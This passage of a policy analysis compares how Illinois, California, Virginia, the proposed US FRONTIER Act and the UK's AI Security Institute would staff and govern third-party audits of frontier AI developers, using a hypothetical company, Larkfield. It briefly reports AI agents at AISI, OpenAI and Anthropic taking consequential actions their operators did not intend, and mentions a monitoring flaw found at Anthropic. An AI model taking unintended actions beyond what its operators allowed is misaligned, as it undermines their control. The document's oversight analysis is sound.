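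Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, by contrast, easily satisfy the requirement for technical expertise but have little experience of formal audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins predicts in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the tests of competence and independence will significantly shrink the pool of candidates in the short term. It advises developers to start looking now and to consider firms from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity auditing. A joint team of auditors and evaluators would be the obvious solution, and the Act does not prevent one.

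Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) note in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California and Virginia have begun work on official schemes of their own. In Illinois, Larkfield first decides whether its auditor is competent. If the attorney general disagrees, the remedy is to sue Larkfield for failing to have the legally required audit.

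### Financial interests and fees

A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor for its services, but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the results.

The Act sets no minimum shareholding, so an audit firm that owned any shares in Larkfield would be ineligible. This bar doesn't expressly cover the firm's staff. If the lead auditor personally owned Larkfield shares, the audit could probably go ahead, but the report would have to disclose the conflict. Brundage and colleagues would have barred that person from leading the audit.

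The Act is less clear about auditors that do other business with the developer. A consultancy might earn $40 million a year by installing Larkfield's models for customers, and offer to do the audit for $2 million. The Act does not define "financial interest", but it says that a developer may pay its auditor. That exception would hardly be needed if the term meant only ownership, which suggests a wider meaning. On the wider meaning, the consultancy's stake in Larkfield's success should disqualify it. Its lawyers could reply that the $40 million is also payment for services, which the Act permits. Disqualifying the consultancy fits the purpose of the law better, because the exception would otherwise excuse almost any commercial tie. Accenture would face this question if it wanted to audit Anthropic.

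The ban on financial interests also names only the developer and the auditor. The Act defines "affiliate" and counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million, but the independence test does not mention them. The ban might therefore not cover an auditor owned by Larkfield's sister company, although a court could easily find that its audit was not "independent". Nor does the ban cover investment by a competitor, such as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire.

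Malackowski and Malackowski, by contrast, overstate the statute's restrictions. They write that many evaluation laboratories have research relationships with the companies they would examine and that the statute forbids this, but the statute forbids financial interests. An evaluator that has worked with Larkfield for years without owning shares or taking a fee could still qualify, and one that Larkfield had paid for earlier tests probably could too. Malackowski and Malackowski run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if the laboratories were disqualified.

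The ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's results removes the most direct incentive to please the client. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please Larkfield, which can hire someone else next year.

### Whose auditing standards apply

Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice (2026), a trade association that asked the governor to veto the bill, says companies cannot comply with this requirement because no such standards exist for frontier model safety.

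NetChoice added the last few words of that objection; the Act refers to auditing standards, not standards of model safety. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is an established term for the rules on auditing financial statements. The profession has related rules for checking other things, such as whether a company has obeyed a law or a contract. These rules cover independence, planning, evidence, documentation and reporting. An auditor can follow most of them at an AI company without knowing how safe a model ought to be, because the audit under SB 315 covers only whether the company obeyed Section 10 and kept its promises.

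If the accountants' rules apply, they fill some gaps in the Act. They are stricter than the Act about independence, so a firm could have trouble auditing controls it designed. They also require auditors to keep a record of their evidence. Larkfield would have to reconcile its limits on note-taking with this requirement, for instance by storing the auditor's files on Larkfield's premises.

If a developer's framework contains no measure of compliance, auditors cannot supply one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a typical current commitment: "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that a company had broken this commitment. A developer can therefore make its audit easier by writing a vague framework.

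"Best practices" is even vaguer. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 and the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are serious proposals, but neither is generally accepted. The Transparency Coalition says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the one published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute. That framework is voluntary and covers risk management, not auditing. By 2028, the best evidence of accepted practice may be what the first few auditors have done.

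Larkfield and its auditor will choose the standards, because the Act doesn't appoint anyone else to do so. The attorney general can contest their choice in court. The emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, as NYU Stern's centre recommends. The guidance would have the most influence if the agency published it before developers sign their first contracts.

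### Two lawful audits of Larkfield

Larkfield makes three promises in its framework. A safety committee will review all test results before each release. Nobody will copy the model's weights without two approvals. The company will test every new model for biological risk using its strongest methods for drawing out hidden abilities.

In its first year under the law, Larkfield breaks all three. The committee reviewed one model two days after its release. Engineers have been copying weights with a backup tool that does not require approval or appear in the access log. The biology team, short of time, ran only its basic tests on the newest model and described them in its report as the full set. A deeper flaw is that Larkfield's framework sets the threshold for dangerous biological ability far too high.

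For the first audit, Larkfield hires the accounting firm, which by now has worked with its specialist for a year. The auditors read the framework, the committee's minutes, the test reports and a sample of the access log. For the second audit, Larkfield hires a joint team from the same firm and an independent evaluator. The team reads the same documents, interviews twenty employees in private, tests the model and tries to copy the weights. In both cases, Larkfield pays a fixed fee, neither side has a financial interest in the other, and the lead auditor signs a report containing everything required.

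| Failure at Larkfield | Document review | Testing and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Committee met after a release | Finds it from the dates | Finds it from the dates |
| Weights copied with an unlogged tool | Misses it, since every copy in the log has two approvals | Likely to find it, from an engineer's remark or by trying to make a copy |
| Biology tests weaker than promised | Misses it unless the specialist spots a gap in the test report | Likely to find it by asking the testers or by getting a higher score from the model |
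| Danger threshold set too high | Need not report it | May notice it but need not report it |

The first auditor could honestly conclude that Larkfield had substantially complied, apart from one late meeting. The second would probably report two serious deviations, though it might miss them because employees can keep quiet and testers can fail to get a model's best performance. But direct access can expose faults that documents do not show, such as the monitoring flaw that METR's employee found at Anthropic in March.

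The strongest objection to a document review concerns internal controls. The auditor has to assess whether the people in charge of safety have real power, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that in detail without speaking to them or their colleagues. However, the Act does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper notes. Latham & Watkins gives as examples a chief safety officer, board oversight, procedures for escalating incidents and periodic internal reviews. All of these leave a paper trail, so an auditor could write about them at length without an interview.

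Neither audit has to address the threshold. The required recommendations concern how Larkfield can comply better, not whether its framework is good enough. Larkfield could correct everything in the second report and still lawfully release a dangerous model. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a weak description would pass.

Readers could tell the two audits apart by the methods sections of the published reports, unless Larkfield redacted too much. Larkfield has reason to prefer the first audit because it costs less and gives the attorney general less information.

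### CCIA's objection and the lead time

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are technology and communications firms, asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill. CCIA (2026) argued that no credible or standardised system exists for these audits. It pointed to the lack of recognised certification, licensing and oversight for AI auditors, and predicted inconsistent audits that would become "process for process's sake". It said Illinois should first find out whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply and how the state could hold them accountable. It cited Virginia as a model because the legislature there had ordered a study before imposing any duty.

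Other trade associations agreed, but their agreement adds little. NetChoice sent its letter three days before CCIA, and the central passage is almost word for word the same. CTA, which represents the consumer technology industry, made a slightly different point, that the market does not yet have enough qualified auditors. All three represent companies that would rather not have the audit requirement. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for audits, supported the bill.

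CCIA is right that the institutions are missing, and Malackowski and Malackowski, who welcome the law, describe the same gap. But people can have the necessary skills without a certificate. Accounting and security firms already check whether companies follow their own written rules, and a few evaluators know how to test frontier models. They need to learn to work together, which is much easier than inventing a profession. CCIA's better argument is that the audit could become an empty process, and the document review of Larkfield shows how that could happen without anyone breaking the law.

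The law's supporters reply that auditors will appear because developers must hire them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the 2028 start, just under eighteen months after the law was signed, leaves enough time. It expects the requirement to spur expertise and standards across the country. Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the profession always forms after the need for it, and they give historical examples. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 created rules for auditors of companies that sold shares to the public.

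These examples make it plausible that a profession will form, but not that it will form by 2028. The securities laws were also easier to meet because the United States already had licensed accountants in 1933. Eighteen months is enough time for an audit firm to hire specialists, agree on methods with an evaluator and run a trial, but not to train many new experts or build a trusted accreditation system.

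The market that the law creates for auditors is also small and not certain to last. Only a few companies are likely to meet both thresholds, and each needs one audit a year. Congress might also override the state's law. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes a draft bill that would do so. A large accounting firm can take the risk of hiring for these audits because its new staff could do other work, but a small non-profit would find that harder.

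Even so, Illinois had a good reason not to wait for a study. Few firms would prepare for audits that might never become compulsory, so a study could easily have found the same shortage two years later. A fixed date gives them a reason to start preparing. The law's weakness is that it doesn't direct anyone to develop standards before then.

Unlike the EU code, the Act makes no exception for a developer that searches for an auditor and finds none. NetChoice concluded that companies would face penalties for failing to do the impossible. The attorney general could decline to pursue a company that had searched in good faith, and a court could set a small penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A developer is unlikely to reach that point, however. There is no approved list of auditors, and a modest firm can argue that it meets the competence test, so Larkfield will almost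 certainly find someone willing to sign.

The first official opportunity to correct this may not come until 1 January 2029, the deadline for the emergency management agency to send legislators a report with any changes to the Act that it recommends. Some developers may not have received their first audit by then.

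## Licensing and registration of auditors in California, Virginia and Congress

Illinois leaves each developer to judge whether its auditor is competent. California, Virginia and Congress have looked at having someone else make that judgement by registering, approving or licensing auditors. California has passed two laws, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. Virginia has ordered a study. The most demanding scheme is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

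| Measure | Legal status | What an assessor needs before starting | Must a developer hire one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Registration, without a test of competence | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nothing, but may seek designation as an IVO, which depends on expertise | No |
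| California Assure Act (AB 1) | Bill introduced 7 December 2026 | From 2029, registration under AB 1405 if the work checks controls required by state law | Yes, for major AI companies |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026; orders a study | Nothing yet | No |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill introduced 23 July 2026 | No licence; the developer judges competence | Yes, if it is "large" |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Same bill | A federal licence | Yes, if it is "very large" |

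### What California's registry checks

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registering is easy. An applicant gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it does audits, any certifications it holds and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It may redact trade secrets. The agency then issues a number and publishes the entry.

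Registration records who an auditor is and how it claims to work, but the law does not tell the agency to check whether the auditor is competent. An applicant who has never audited anything could list no certifications, describe a plausible procedure and get the same kind of number as a firm with twenty years' experience. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement by the state. But auditors must show their number in all their advertising, which does not have to carry that warning, and some customers will take the number for a mark of quality.

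AB 1405 requires competence only once an auditor takes on a job, when the people assigned to it must together have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise. This is better than the Illinois wording, which lets a firm rely on experts who never work on the audit. But the agency would normally learn of a breach only from a complaint, because the auditor gives its report to the client and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. A client that wanted a lenient audit will not complain about getting one, so the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation, are the most likely to complain. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general and, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the violation, remove the auditor from the registry.

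The rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. They cover business and employment relationships, as well as financial ones, that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. A consultancy that earned $40 million a year from installing Larkfield's models would struggle to pass this test. Auditors may not assess controls they designed, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while working on its audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this, so job talks can begin as soon as the audit ends.

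Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules and makes it easier for them to enter the field. The California Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints against them, so it may have to decide whether an audit team knew enough about frontier models.

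AB 1405 requires registration only for audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the California bills, describes the law more broadly, writing that it stops unregistered people from conducting "an AI audit". If Larkfield hires a firm to check whether it follows the framework that SB 53 requires, the firm must register. Biologists who test whether Larkfield's model can help make a weapon probably don't have to, because they are examining the model itself. It is less clear whether people who test the model's safeguards must register, since a safeguard could be one of the systems that Larkfield needs for compliance.

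### California's optional IVO designation

The second law, SB 813, creates a designation that does depend on expertise. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI model's risks, have staff with enough technical expertise and manage their conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for example after a security lapse or a misleading audit report.

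Legislators left the agency to decide how much expertise is enough. It will consult working groups that must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, so in 2028 California could have a full set of criteria but no organization that has met them.

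An IVO must have no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. The EU's Code of Practice uses almost the same phrase but adds financial dependence. SB 813 only requires that financial relationships do not affect the IVO's judgement, and it allows the company to pay market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result. A firm that earned half its income from Larkfield would have a better chance of qualifying in California than under a strict reading of the EU code.

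Developers do not have to use an IVO. The first version of the bill would have given them a strong reason to do so (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used a certificate to create a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed the presumption. They then planned a new state commission, which some summaries of the law still mention, before giving the job to the existing agency. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

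Dropping the presumption was probably right, because developers seeking its legal protection would have looked for the most lenient certifier. But dropping it also removed most of the demand for IVOs, so a company that spends a year qualifying as one may find that no client needs it.

The definitions may also leave it unclear whether a laboratory that only tests models can register as an IVO. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes a draft that counted assessments under an "advanced safety standard" as audits, alongside checks of compliance with state law. The final definition of an audit covers only compliance controls, and an IVO is defined as an auditor that does such work. However, another clause says an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. The agency should make clear that laboratories that only test models can apply, since these are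 the specialists California most needs to attract.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation. That describes the process fairly, but McNerney wrote the bill and has good reason to stress its importance.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examined California's approach in November in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while public bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Carnegie considers SB 53 a critical first step and expects early choices, such as how detailed a company's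 framework must be, to shape the results for years.

Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, two at Coefficient Giving, and one at Transluce, which evaluates models. A member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. These organisations' interests differ, since Transluce could gain from more evaluation while Anthropic and OpenAI would bear much of the cost.

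### The Assure Act and Virginia's study

The Assure Act could create the demand for auditors that California's two laws do not. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office announced the bill's introduction on 7 December in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI are co-sponsors. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. State officials could halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report.

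Auditors stationed inside a company have less time for other companies than those who visit once a year. METR has assigned six employees to Anthropic, and a law requiring similar teams at several companies could quickly use up the supply of specialist evaluators. AB 1405's registry would not help much, because registering more auditors does not make them more skilled.

Virginia is studying how to license IVOs before legislating, an approach that CCIA cited as a model for Illinois. HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a licensing law, under either an existing state agency or a new one. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The study would be most useful if it proposed a test of competence that other states could copy.

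### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and that the House referred it to two committees. If the bill has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, the bill is the frontier oversight part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that appeared seven weeks before the bill.

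The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold for a frontier model as Illinois, more than 10^26 operations. The bill sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years, counting those of affiliates. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. For a very large developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

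Because the federal bill counts spending, it would cover companies that the Illinois law would miss. If Larkfield had earned $300 million over three years and spent $2 billion, it would be too small for the Illinois audit but would count as large under the federal bill. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models within the law.

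Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit, starting one year after enactment or 90 days after it first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. The auditors would not need a licence and would face the same competence test as in Illinois, so the accounting firm with one specialist could also bid for Larkfield's federal audit.

The audit would be somewhat stronger than in Illinois. The auditor would have access to personnel and systems as well as documents, so Larkfield could not limit the review to paperwork if the auditor reasonably needed more. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for Larkfield to escape scrutiny by writing a vague one. The government might also see more of the results. One clause gives officials access only to the redacted audit report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication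 to send the Under Secretary the full version.

### How IVO assessment would work

Very large developers would need an IVO as well as an auditor. The auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework, and the IVO would assess whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards were adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the likelihood and size of both. There is no accepted way to calculate this, so much would depend on the IVO's judgement.

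| Step | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary issues rules for licensing IVOs | 180 days after enactment |
| Very large developer retains an IVO | One year after the first licence goes to an IVO with capacity for a client, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, whichever is later |
| IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary together | At least every six months |
| Developer describes its response to the IVO | 14 days after receiving the report |
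| IVO gives an opinion on that response | 7 days later |
| IVO reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
| IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after determining that it exists |

Suppose Larkfield has grown large enough to need an IVO, and its framework still sets the danger threshold for biological weapons far too high. The Illinois auditor did not have to report this flaw, but the IVO would, along with the changes it recommended. Larkfield and the Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time, so Larkfield could not delay or edit the Under Secretary's copy. If Larkfield had refused access to some of its tests, the report would have to disclose that too.

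The bill itself would require Larkfield to explain what it planned to do, but not to follow the advice. The licensing rules could make some corrections compulsory, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings. But a developer could keep its model on the market after an unfavourable opinion unless the licensing rules or an emergency order prevented it.

If the IVO determined that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The 72 hours run from the IVO's determination, so an IVO with alarming but inconclusive results could lawfully continue testing for weeks. Some delay is sensible because a false alarm could shut down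 a useful model, but this rule gives a cautious or captured IVO considerable discretion over when to refer.

An IVO could subcontract parts of the work to specialists but would remain responsible for all of it. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An accounting firm could therefore lead an assessment and hire one organisation for biology and another for hacking, the kind of team Brundage and colleagues recommend.

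The bill also protects licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This could attract firms that would otherwise fear a ruinous lawsuit over one mistake, but it also gives IVOs less reason to be careful. The bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, so the main penalty for poor work would be losing the licence.

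### Effects on state audit laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about frontier risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, which shows that the sponsors meant to displace existing laws. A state might still argue that an obligation already in its law in 2026 was not "new".

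The Assure Act would directly conflict with the bill because the act would require developers to accept outside auditors. AB 1405 and SB 813 might survive, since they regulate auditors and do not require developers to be audited. But they would have less effect if the federal law displaced SB 53, because Larkfield would then have little reason to buy an audit of its compliance with SB 53.

The bill would also leave a gap between state and federal audits, because the clause that overrides state laws would take effect immediately but the first federal audits would not be due for a year. If Congress passed the bill in December 2027, it would cancel the Illinois audit requirement just before it began in January 2028, and developers would have until December 2028 to retain a federal auditor. The IVO duty would start even later. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until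 its federal replacement began.

### Supporters, critics and their interests

The main argument for licensed IVOs is that private specialists can learn faster than a government department. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says the FRONTIER Act uses these specialists' expertise, capacity and competitive incentives, while the Commerce Department sets the criteria and intervenes only in an emergency. Competition can improve methods, but a developer choosing between two licensed IVOs may prefer the more lenient one.

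Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, has been central to this idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the California bill, so Fathom is promoting its own design. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield blamed a lack of legal demand more than a lack of talent. SB 813 is a poor test of their theory because it creates a title but no demand.

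OpenAI's support is more surprising, because the company would probably have to pay for both an auditor and an IVO. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior executive endorsed the plan. But OpenAI would gain from having a single national law in place of several state laws, and it could tell customers that a licensed body had assessed it. These interests are a reason to examine the clause on state laws as closely as the one on licences, though they don't make the argument wrong.

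The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal's report on a committee hearing, the Chamber warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that could face audits, but the final law does little to address its objection. Legislators moved the start date from 2027 to 2029, a year after the IVO criteria are due, but those criteria do not apply to ordinary registrants. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld, head of the Transparency Coalition, compared AI auditors to financial auditors. That comparison supports the Chamber's objection, because financial auditors must qualify for a licence.

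Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but says oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. He was writing in the accounting trade press, whose readers could win some of the verification work, but his point about records is sound. The bill requires developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but does not require them to log safety decisions as they make them. If Larkfield had copied its weights with an unlogged tool before an IVO arrived, the IVO would have to reconstruct what happened.

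Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, proposes starting with binding federal standards and government examiners. Accredited private verifiers would help only once there was a robust market "that can resist capture". The plan addresses independence better than it addresses the shortage of evaluators. Government examiners would not depend on a developer for their next contract, and they could start work before any licensing scheme was ready. But the government would need to recruit from the same small group of experts, usually at lower pay than developers offer.

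The proposed licensing office may not be ready either. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for establishing the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, then assigning the post a long list of duties. Within 180 days, the office would have to write rules for frameworks, for IVO licences and for deciding when a modified model needs a new risk assessment. The bill lets the office charge developers the cost of registering them but provides no separate budget for licensing.

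### A strict licence and an easy one

Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find that it was independent of "the artificial intelligence industry" and that every element of its plan was adequate to "ensure" acceptable safety. Taken literally, these conditions might exclude every applicant. An IVO's income would come from AI companies, and most specialist evaluators also rely on developers for access and have staff with ties to them. No test can ensure that a frontier model is safe. The office would therefore have to read the conditions more loosely, and the bill gives little guidance on how loosely.

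Keeping a licence could be as hard as getting one, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception would be if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give IVOs a good reason to look hard for failures, but it could also encourage them to recommend every precaution they could think of to protect themselves. If an IVO with three clients lost its licence over one of them, the other two would need a new assessor at once.

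The bill allows for a shortage of IVOs by delaying the duty to hire one until the first IVO has a licence and room for a client. Every very large developer then has one year to hire an IVO, even if the first IVO can take only one of them. Suppose the office licenses its first IVO on 1 March 2028 and five developers are covered. All five must have an IVO by 1 March 2029. If the licensed firms can serve only three by then, the other two will break the law, because the bill makes no exception for developers that cannot find one. Each would face a possible penalty of $1 million a day.

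The Attorney General would probably not seek the full amount from a company that had tried. The greater danger is that the Under Secretary would come under pressure to license two weaker firms before the deadline, which could make a strict licence easy to get without any change to the law. If the office worried about shortages, it could instead postpone the first licence, which would postpone the whole duty.

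Subcontracting would ease the shortage but could also make it harder to see. Four accounting firms might each obtain a licence by naming the same biology laboratory as their subcontractor. The official list would show four IVOs, although the laboratory could work on only one assessment at a time. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. It should count the people available to assess each risk as well as the licences. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might be very few IVOs.

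Congress could make the scheme safer by delaying the duty until licensed IVOs together had enough capacity for all covered developers. It could set a final date, after which government examiners would fill any gap. The office could also license organisations for particular risks, as the EU does when it designates notified bodies by product and technology. A biology laboratory could then qualify for the work it does well without needing expertise in corporate governance.

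California has the opposite problem, because almost anyone can register. AB 1405 is therefore unlikely to cause a shortage, but the list will not help Larkfield's customers tell a good auditor from a bad one. The agency can already adopt further standards of competence for registered auditors. It could base standards for audits of frontier developers on the IVO criteria due in 2028, and keep simpler rules for simpler audits. If it did so before registration became compulsory in 2029, auditors would have about a year to find out what expertise they lacked and hire for it.

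## The United Kingdom's state evaluator and voluntary assurance market

Illinois requires developers to hire auditors and relies on the market to supply them. By contrast, the United Kingdom's government runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the world's largest teams testing frontier models, but no British law requires developers to use AISI or any other evaluator. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found in November that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised as minister for AI to "legislate wherever necessary", but the government has not announced a frontier AI bill.

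### What the AI Security Institute can do

The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. It reports on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government promised it another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By comparison, the largest private assessment team whose size is public had about two and a half full-time staff.

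The AI Security Institute's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, describes AISI as the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks. AISI may not stay the best funded, because Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest about £150 million a year in their joint evaluation work, more than twice AISI's regular budget.

AISI pays less than private employers, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing leading technical talent into government. Some of its senior staff used to lead teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton) describes engineers from American developers who serve a "tour of duty" at AISI and may then join British start-ups. AISI does not depend on developers' fees, but some of its staff, like private evaluators,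 have personal ties to the companies whose models they test.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also tracks how fast models improve. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the most recent models well ahead of that trend. AISI also published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Few private evaluators work on manipulation, although it is one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must consider. AISI covers most of the other three, including hacking, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons, but its published priorities do not mention radiological or nuclear weapons.

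A state evaluator can also use information that private evaluators rarely see. To judge whether a model makes a biological attack more likely, an evaluator needs to know where real attackers usually fail, because help could be decisive there but adds little danger at steps they have already mastered. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that this analysis often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm, which state-backed evaluators can build into their tests. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. A private evaluator could hire people with security clearances, but the government would still decide what to show them.

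The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models from developers that have not invited outside evaluators. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI does not need a developer's permission for such tests, but it can run them only after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

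Even AISI has had trouble running its tests safely. In the summer of 2026, according to Narayan, AI agents at several organisations, including AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, took consequential actions that their operators did not intend. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access. It stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results, and is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Smaller evaluators that run similar tests will need the same kinds of precautions, which will make it more expensive to qualify as an evaluator. The interruption also shows the risk of relying on one public body, because all the affected work stopped at once.

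### Whether AISI can fill the private gap

AISI cannot compel a developer to share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of both developers and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is more than half of the four weeks that the EU code suggests for testing. A developer relying on AISI to test a model just before release would have had to postpone the release or go without the test.

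The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It lists the lack of a legal right of access among ten gaps in the British system. Such a right would strengthen AISI's position with companies that want to sell in the UK. But most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and could respond by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere.

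AISI also chooses what to test. In *Early lessons*, written before AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. Suppose Larkfield's next model is unusually good at biology but behind its competitors in general ability, and Larkfield needs a biology evaluator in April. It asks AISI, which is busy with a stronger model from another company and has no duty to accept the request.

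If AISI did accept, it might not test the model in depth. *Early lessons* describes a pilot scheme in which AISI starts with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, its staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as designing new ways around the safeguards. Only a large jump or further alarming results lead to several weeks of work with outside experts, which can include uplift studies. This is a sensible way to ration scarce staff, but AISI acknowledges that the first stage gives low confidence about the limits of a model's abilities, and Larkfield's model might never get beyond that stage.

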